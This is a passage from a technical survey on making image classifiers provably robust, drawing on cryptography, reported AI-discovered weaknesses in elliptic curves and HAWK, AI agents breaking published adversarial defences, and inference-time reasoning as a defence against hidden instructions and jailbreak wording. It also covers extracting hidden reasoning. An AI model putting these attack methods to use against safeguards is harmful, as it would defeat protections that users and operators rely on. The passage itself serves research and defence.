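A hypothetical attack that takes k^(log₂ k) steps, where k is the security parameter, would need 2¹⁰⁰ steps for k = 1,024 and 2¹²¹ for k = 2,048. An exponential attack that takes 2^(k/10) steps would go from about 2¹⁰² to about 2²⁰⁵. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) makes the related point that weakening a hardness assumption doesn't necessarily break a scheme. Even if P = NP, the damage would depend on how fast the resulting algorithms were.

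Much less is public about the discoveries that caused the greatest alarm. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency urged operators of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. The NSA (2026) said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affect "some cryptographic systems currently in use". Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said that these weaknesses don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, are unrelated to the lattice papers and pose no immediate threat to the public. They are withholding their methods. Neither the companies nor the NSA has named the affected schemes, so it is not publicly known which hardness assumption has weakened.

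Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, examined the NSA's list of algorithms that organizations should look for in their systems. The list includes 256-bit elliptic curves, which secure most connections that aren't yet post-quantum, but not RSA. He infers that these curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, and that the attack runs on ordinary computers. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, is more cautious and advises assuming that anything with RSA or elliptic curves is affected (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

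VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the labs haven't cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. That would be consistent with an attack that is faster than older ones but still needs a lot of computation, though nobody has confirmed this.

VandeHei also reports that the US administration asked the labs to pause this work, and that it is unclear whether all of them did. The joint statement doesn't mention a pause. Shafi Goldwasser, who co-wrote the 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors, opposes slowing the research. Goldwasser (2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*) accepts that labs should disclose dangerous findings carefully, because operators need time to respond. But she argues that nobody can confine mathematical discoveries to one country or a few labs, and that people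 should trust a scheme because it has withstood determined attacks. She recommends choosing parameter sizes that leave a margin for better attacks by AI. Her argument is strongest where a replacement is ready, as it is for elliptic curves, but most defences for classifiers have none.

### What a broken assumption would do to a robust classifier

Most of the theorems about robust classifiers don't depend on a particular scheme. The signature constructions need only a sufficiently hard one-way function, so a designer can replace a broken signature scheme with another. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green on two possibilities worse than a single broken scheme. One is that AI undermines all the hard problems cryptographers use, which would also break the signature constructions. The other is that we live in "Minicrypt", a hypothetical world where one-way functions exist but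 public-key encryption doesn't, and where the signature constructions would still work.

The streaming algorithm of Ajtai and colleagues and the binary codes of Silbak and Wichs, which are based on learning with errors, both rely on unstructured lattices. Anthropic reported no better attack on such lattices, and CIRG notes that some of the new results strengthen the theory behind them.

Replacing a signature scheme can still require much longer signatures and keys. The earlier example with 784-bit images used a 384-bit signature and a 768-bit verification key. Those sizes are for a scheme on the BLS12-381 curve, one of the curves Valsorda suspects are affected. In the smallest version of ML-DSA, a signature has 19,360 bits and a verification key has 10,496.

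An unbounded attacker may then need up to 19,370 flips, 10 in the image and the rest in the signature. The theorem guarantees a separation only if the code that protects the key can correct at least that many. If the code can correct flips in a tenth of its bits, as before, the coded key grows from 10,000 bits to about 194,000. A HAWK signature would have been only 4,440 bits long, but HAWK is the scheme that Claude weakened.

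Cameras raise a more immediate problem. The C2PA standard for signed photographs permits signatures based on 256-bit elliptic curves. If Valsorda is right, someone who can afford the attack could forge a camera's signature and get any picture past a classifier that trusts such signatures. The NSA warns that keys and algorithms built into hardware may be difficult or impossible to update.

Unlike the sender of an encrypted message, the operator of a classifier can still limit the damage later. An eavesdropper can record a message today and decrypt it in ten years, and nothing the sender does after the recording will help. A forged signature fools the classifier only if the classifier still accepts the old signature scheme, so the operator can limit the damage by refusing that scheme, although this also means refusing legitimate cameras that still use it.

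### Automating the experts who break defences

Scarce expertise also affects how much we should trust an unproved assumption. People believe that factoring is hard mainly because many able mathematicians have failed to find a fast method. Hardly anyone has tried to break Shi and colleagues' assumption about networks trained on secret groupings of labels. As AI makes such attempts easier, assumptions that withstand them will become more trustworthy, and AI may seriously test neglected ones for the first time. Valsorda finds the lattice result mildly reassuring because the labs evidently examined ML-KEM and ML-DSA and this was the best attack they found.

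Many defences for image classifiers don't rest on a hardness assumption. Those with uninformative gradients, for example, lasted until someone worked out a suitable attack. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can work out such attacks without human help. The benchmark contains defences from published research and simpler versions written as exercises, and an agent has to produce adversarial examples against the defended classifier.

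| Agent's language model | Exercises broken | Published defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Best on the exercises | 75% | 13% |
| Best on the published defences | 54% | 21% |

The exercises isolate the idea behind a defence, while the published defences come with the researchers' own code, which is often hard to understand and run. The gap between 75% and 13% suggests that much of the difficulty of attacking the published defences came from their code. Confusing code is poor protection, because a better programmer can work through it without new mathematics.

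These scores come from models available in early 2025 and probably far underestimate what agents can break now. The HAWK attack shows that by July 2026 a model could make progress on a scheme already under professional scrutiny. However, that attack comes from a different field, and some of the remaining defences may be hard to break because they actually reduce the number of adversarial examples.

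Attacks on classifiers are also well suited to automation because they are easy to check. Green (2026), in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results*, contrasts the HAWK attack, which anyone can check by running the code for a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, with the AES speed-up, which is harder to check. Even a computer-verified proof may need an expert to confirm that it states the right theorem. An adversarial example, like the HAWK attack, can be checked by running it, so an agent can make thousands of attempts and keep the ones that work without asking anyone.

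### A falling cost against a longer key

Suppose breaking a defence takes $10,000 worth of expert work today, and AI halves this cost every four months. The table compares the defence with a cryptographic key whose cost to break also halves every four months. Adding one bit to the key doubles the cost of breaking it, which cancels one halving.

| After | Cost of breaking the defence | Key bits needed to keep pace |
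|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $1,250 | 3 |
| 2 years | $156 | 6 |
| 3 years | $20 | 9 |
| 5 years | $0.31 | 15 |

The four-month halving time is invented, but any steady rate of decline would have the same effect, and the rate would change only how soon it happens. To keep the cost of breaking the defence at $10,000, its designer would have to make it twice as hard to break every four months, and nobody has a general method for doing that.

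A designer can add a large safety margin by choosing a longer key. If an attacker can try 2⁸⁰ keys today and the cost per key halves every four months, trying every 128-bit key will come within the same budget after 48 halvings, or 16 years. For a 256-bit key, it will take 176 halvings, or nearly 59 years. In AES, the longer key increases the number of rounds from 10 to 14, so encryption takes about 40% more computation.

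The $10,000 figure may even overstate the protection, because it is the cost of finding the first attack. Once someone has published a program that defeats a defence, the next attacker only has to run it, whereas recovering one person's random 128-bit key doesn't help an attacker recover anyone else's.

Defenders can also use AI agents to attack a defence before deploying it, which should eliminate many weak designs. But suppose that designing a new defence costs $100,000 and that this cost also halves every four months. The attacker would still pay a tenth of what the defender pays. Cheaper computing does favour the defender when a defence relies on a cryptographic key, because the defender can use a longer key and each added bit doubles the attacker's work.

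Mathematical progress is uneven, and one new algorithm can eliminate a security margin that was expected to last decades. The best published attacks on a 256-bit elliptic curve take about 2¹²⁸ steps, the square root of the number of points on the curve. An algorithm that needed only the fourth root would take 2⁶⁴ steps, which a rich organization could manage. On a 384-bit curve, the same algorithm would take 2⁹⁶ steps, about four billion times as many. This hypothetical example shows why Valsorda can regard 384-bit curves as a possible stopgap even if 256-bit curves have failed. Longer keys would hardly help against a fast polynomial-time algorithm.

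### Buying robustness with more computation per answer

A defender can also use more computation on each input. Gluch and colleagues proved that computing after seeing the question can help in their specially built generative tasks. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya, Barak and colleagues tested this in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) on two OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, which write out intermediate steps before answering. The attacks included altered images, long series of misleading examples, and instructions hidden in text the model had to read.

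The researchers varied how long the models reasoned and, in several tests, the resources available to the attacker. They did not train the models on the attacks. In many cases, the share of successful attacks fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer. But more reasoning didn't reliably help when the rules for refusing requests were ambiguous, since an attacker could look for wording that the rules seemed to allow. Some attacks also got the model to reason less.

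Observing no successful attacks in a test is a much weaker guarantee than a negligible success rate. If 1,000 attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be about 0.3%. At that rate, an attacker who made 10,000 similar attempts would expect about 30 successes.

Another weakness is the ratio between the computation each side needs. Doubling the length of a good cryptographic key squares the computation needed to search for it. In Gluch and colleagues' theorem guaranteeing an attack or a defence, a defender who doubles his computation can withstand an attacker with about 41% more computation. No theorem gives such a ratio for reasoning models. If doubling the defender's computation only doubled the computation needed for an attack, the side with more computing power would win.

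In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found similar gains when they forced smaller open models to reason for longer. They assumed that the attacker couldn't see or exploit the intermediate steps. When the attacker could, longer reasoning made the models less robust. For example, if each step independently has a 0.1% chance of revealing something harmful, the chance that at least one step does so is about 10% over 100 steps and about 63% over 1,000.

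Hiding the reasoning steps doesn't fully solve this. A model that uses tools while it reasons may take a harmful action before its final answer, and attackers have ways to extract hidden reasoning. The benefit therefore depends partly on keeping the reasoning secret, as with the keyed defences.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei, Fort and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that extra reasoning helps less when attackers can use gradients or altered images, and examines when the benefit returns in models that read both images and text. Emphasizing the defensive instructions in the prompt made gradient-based image attacks less successful against models that already had adversarial training, but didn't help models without it. On this evidence, a defender can't rely on extra computation to replace robust training. There is also still no proof that overcoming the remaining protection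 against image attacks would require solving a hard problem.

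## What a proof of security for a deployed classifier would have to contain

Nobody has proved a deployed image classifier secure the way cryptographers prove signature schemes secure. In November 2026, *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* still described robust training of modern large-scale systems as "far from reach", and the theory for provable guarantees as even further behind. But parts of such a proof exist in results about other tasks. The table lists seven components the proof would need and how close existing results come to each.

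| Requirement | Closest existing result |
|---|---|
| A hardness assumption that people study for its own sake | Signed images meet it |
| A reduction with an explicit loss | Signed images meet it |
| A bound that holds over many attempts | Signed images meet it for forgeries, but not for ordinary errors |
| Attackers who choose their starting input | Learners that may abstain meet it for simple labelling rules |
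| A limit on forced rejections | Error-correcting codes meet it, but the source has to encode the data |
| Natural data, with or without a model of them | Learners that may abstain meet it for simple rules, if inputs arrive in batches |
| Allowed changes that match human judgement | None |

### The form of a cryptographic proof

Barthe (2026), in *Formalization of Security*, surveys computer-checked security proofs and explains what a typical one contains. It starts with a security experiment, like the game for classifiers. It then turns any attacker A who wins the experiment into a solver B for some hard problem. In the best case, the winning probabilities p and running times t satisfy

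p_A ≤ p_B + ε and t_B ≤ t_A + δ,

where ε and δ are very small. The reduction is then tight, which means that breaking the system takes about as much work as solving the hard problem. Many reductions are looser. If the proof gives only p_A ≤ 1,000,000 × p_B, for example, it rules out a 1% success rate only if nobody can solve the problem with probability 10⁻⁸. Barthe notes that concrete bounds may be more relevant in practice than asymptotic ones.

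The hard problem must also have been studied for a long time, independently of classifiers. In *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) recall that early cryptographers relied on heuristic arguments and considered a scheme secure until someone broke it. Most defences for classifiers are still at that stage. Signature schemes, by contrast, have had decades of independent scrutiny.

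Barthe warns that reductions are complex and error-prone, which is why cryptographers check some of them with proof assistants. They have checked a key-management protocol that Amazon's cloud service uses, and they have extended the proof for one RSA encryption scheme to cover assembly code. A proof assistant would have caught the swapped labels in the published proof for the always-answering classifier. For signed images, verification like this would have to cover only the signature check and the decoder, because the only property of the neural network that the proof uses is its ordinary error rate α.

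### A worked bound for signed images

Garg and colleagues state their theorem with a negligible term, but their proof gives a more explicit bound:

risk ≤ α + p_forge.

Here p_forge is the best success probability of a forger who does slightly more work than the attacker. The loss is purely additive, so the reduction is tight.

Suppose the signature scheme has 128-bit security, meaning that a forger who takes t steps succeeds with probability at most t/2¹²⁸. This describes the cost of a forgery, not the length of the signature, which is usually longer. Let the attacker take 2⁸⁰ steps, or about 10²⁴. The forger has to run the attacker and also answer his queries to the classifier. If the attacker makes 2⁴⁰ queries and each takes 2³⁰ operations, they add 2⁷⁰ steps, or 0.1%. The chance of a forgery is therefore at most about

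2⁸⁰ / 2¹²⁸ = 2⁻⁴⁸ ≈ 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁵.

With α = 2%, the total risk is at most 2.00000000000036%, almost all of it from ordinary error. Halving that error would halve the risk, while moving to 256-bit security would barely change it. But at 90-bit security, the same attacker could forge with probability up to 0.1%, and at 80-bit security the bound would guarantee nothing.

### Many attempts

An attacker who fails once will usually try again. Suppose he receives k random inputs, each signed with its own key, and can divide his 2⁸⁰ steps among them as he likes. The forger now has to hide the key he wants to break among k − 1 keys that he generated himself, and he has one chance in k that the attacker breaks the right one. The reduction therefore loses a factor of k. The attacker's chance of at least one success is at most

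1 − (1 − α)ᵏ + k × 2⁻⁴⁸.

| Inputs tried | At least one ordinary error (α = 2%) | At least one forgery, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 10 | 18% | 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 100 | 87% | 3.6 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 1,000,000 | practically certain | 3.6 × 10⁻⁹ |

The signature remains secure even with the looser reduction, but the classifier doesn't. An attacker can submit unmodified inputs and hope that the classifier gets one wrong. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) calls this the test set attack. Keeping the attacker's chance of success below 1% over a million attempts would require an error rate α of about 10⁻⁸. To confirm that rate, the classifier would have to classify about 300 million correctly labelled test images without a mistake.

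Gilmer and colleagues also point out that a defence that increases ordinary error makes this attack easier. In the networks of Melis and colleagues, the teacher errs on 11% of clean images and the certifiable student errs on 21%. An attacker who submits ten random images therefore has a 70% chance of at least one error from the teacher and a 90% chance from the student.

An attacker can reuse any error he finds. A signature doesn't stop this, because the input is genuine. Micali and colleagues' communication scheme used a counter to reject old messages, and a classifier could similarly refuse inputs it has seen before. But an attacker who controls the scene can photograph it again to get a new input.

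### Attackers who choose where to start

In Garg and colleagues' game, the challenger draws the starting input at random, so α is an average over natural inputs. Villa and colleagues define a game for AI systems in general, including classifiers, in which the attacker chooses the input. They measure the attacker's advantage over a baseline of 1 − p, where p is a success rate the system must reach on inputs from any efficient program that isn't given the trained model.

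This baseline can be much higher than the average error. Suppose a classifier errs on 2% of images, all of them dogs in snow, which make up 4% of the data. A program that always picks dogs in snow makes the classifier fail half the time, so the baseline is at least 50%. An attacker who wins 51% of the time then has an advantage of at most one percentage point. If every training run produces a classifier that misclassifies the same photograph, a program that always submits it raises the baseline to 100%, and every classifier trained this way counts as secure. A useful proof therefore also has to bound 1 − p, and testing on random images can't establish that bound.

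Villa and colleagues also count availability as part of security. Their winning condition uses a predicate for whether an answer is correct, useful and harmless, so a needless refusal can count as a win for the attacker. By that standard, anyone can defeat the signed-image classifier by flipping one pixel. The codes of Silbak and Wichs avoid this problem, but only for encoded data.

### A guarantee without a model of the data

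The proof for signed images needs either a program that samples the original images or a stronger assumption about the signatures. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives a guarantee that needs neither. It covers arbitrary inputs from an unbounded attacker who knows everything about the trained classifier. The guarantee relies on the learner being allowed to abstain and seeing the whole batch of unlabelled test inputs before deciding which ones to abstain on.

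The algorithm works as follows:

1. Train a classifier h on n labelled examples.
2. Receive n test inputs, any of which the attacker may have chosen after seeing h.
3. Look for another classifier in the same class that agrees with h on the training examples but disagrees with it on many test inputs.
4. Reject every input on which the two disagree, and repeat until no such classifier remains.

The true labelling rule has to belong to the class. Then, if h were still wrong on many accepted inputs, the true rule would be a classifier of the kind that step 3 looks for, so the search couldn't have ended. The rejected regions contain few training examples, so the algorithm rarely rejects natural inputs that the attacker left alone, and Goldwasser and colleagues also bound these false rejections. The attacker can get his own inputs rejected, but he can't use them to make the algorithm reject many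 of other people's inputs.

The classifier must see the whole batch because the attacker may fill it with copies of a single error. Each copy looks normal, but a dense cluster of them is suspicious, and a classifier that judges one input at a time can't detect the cluster.

The error rate is about √(d/n), ignoring constants and logarithms, where d is the VC dimension of the class and n is the number of examples. With d = 100 and a million examples, that is 1%, compared with 0.01% for ordinary learning. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that the square root is unavoidable. An error rate of 1% still allows 10,000 errors in a batch of a million, so this result doesn't protect against an attacker who needs only one. For a typical neural network with a million parameters, d is at least about a million. With 50,000 training images, the formula then gives an error rate above 100%, so it guarantees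 nothing.

The search in step 3 can also be infeasible. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) gives efficient algorithms for some simple classes when the training inputs come from a known distribution, such as a Gaussian. For a rule that joins s "and" clauses with "or", on d uniformly random bits, the algorithm takes about d^(log² s) steps, which is more than polynomial but much less than exponential. According to *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024), efficient results of this type carry over to test inputs that an attacker chooses, provided the labels contain no noise.

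Photographs don't come from a known distribution. Chandrasekaran and colleagues explain that without one, even learning a rule that requires certain bits to be 1 is as hard as an open problem that most researchers consider intractable. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) notes that a guarantee for arbitrary new inputs must either rely on structural assumptions or allow the classifier to abstain sometimes.

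### Which changes should count

Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by what they may submit. The most restricted attacker may make only changes that nobody can notice. Others may make any change that preserves the content, submit any input that looks genuine, or submit anything that carries their message, as spammers do. The least restricted may submit anything. More than fifty papers on defences limited the attacker to a small norm ball, but Gilmer and colleagues couldn't find a real system whose attackers needed their changes to be unnoticeable. For example, people who illegally stream a boxing match crop the picture or film a screen, and their viewers don't mind the visible changes.

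A norm ball also matches human perception poorly. Shifting a photograph by one pixel is hard to notice but is a large change in every common norm. Gilmer and colleagues tested an MNIST defence that had withstood many attacks limited to changing each pixel by at most 0.3. The defence failed completely when they changed only background pixels and left the digit readable. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also caused a misclassification, after a median of six queries.

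The proof for signed images covers all these changes, but only because the classifier rejects harmless edits along with harmful ones. A classifier that accepts harmless edits needs a definition of "harmless", which is hard to formalize. Counting changed bits is not enough. To check that a changed picture still shows a cat, the challenger would need a program that recognizes cats under attack, which is the robust classifier the defender was trying to build. Villa and colleagues assume a predicate for valid answers and state that nobody can implement it. A panel of people could judge each round instead, which would be slow but adequate for a public challenge. The reduction for signed images would still work, because the forger never has to judge a picture.

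### Whether certificates provide security

Certified defences already come with proofs that need no hardness assumption. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that these proofs don't yet make a model secure.

A certificate doesn't show that the label is right. If an attacker moves a cat picture far enough into the region that the classifier labels "dog", the changed picture can receive a certificate for "dog".

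Second, a certificate in one norm can guarantee little in another. A 224 × 224 colour image might have a certified Euclidean radius of 36/255. Changing all 150,528 values by one colour step (1/255) moves the image a Euclidean distance of 388/255, more than ten times that radius, although hardly anyone would see the difference. The certificate therefore doesn't rule out an adversarial example of this kind. Rotations usually exceed the radius too.

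Third, certificates can help attackers by revealing where not to search. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. This helps against attackers with black-box access, but attackers who have the model can often compute the certificates themselves.

Their last reason is that the word "guarantee" may lead users to neglect other protections, which would make certification "security theater".

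Cullen and colleagues discuss the strongest reply themselves, which is that any certified improvement makes a model more secure, even if not completely secure. They accept this but answer that the false confidence could outweigh the benefit. They support this prediction about people's behavior mainly by analogy with privacy guarantees that companies have used as advertising. Their answer is weak for users who understand the limits of a certificate, because those users can still learn something useful from it. If the received picture has a certificate of radius r, and the attacker moved it by at most r from an original that the classifier labels correctly, then the received picture's label is also correct.

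The objection about norms is more serious, because educating users does not make an attacker stay within r. It would apply equally to a proof of computational robustness that assumes the attacker stays within some distance r. Such a proof might allow a larger r or a more accurate classifier, but a cropped or rotated picture could still fall outside that distance.
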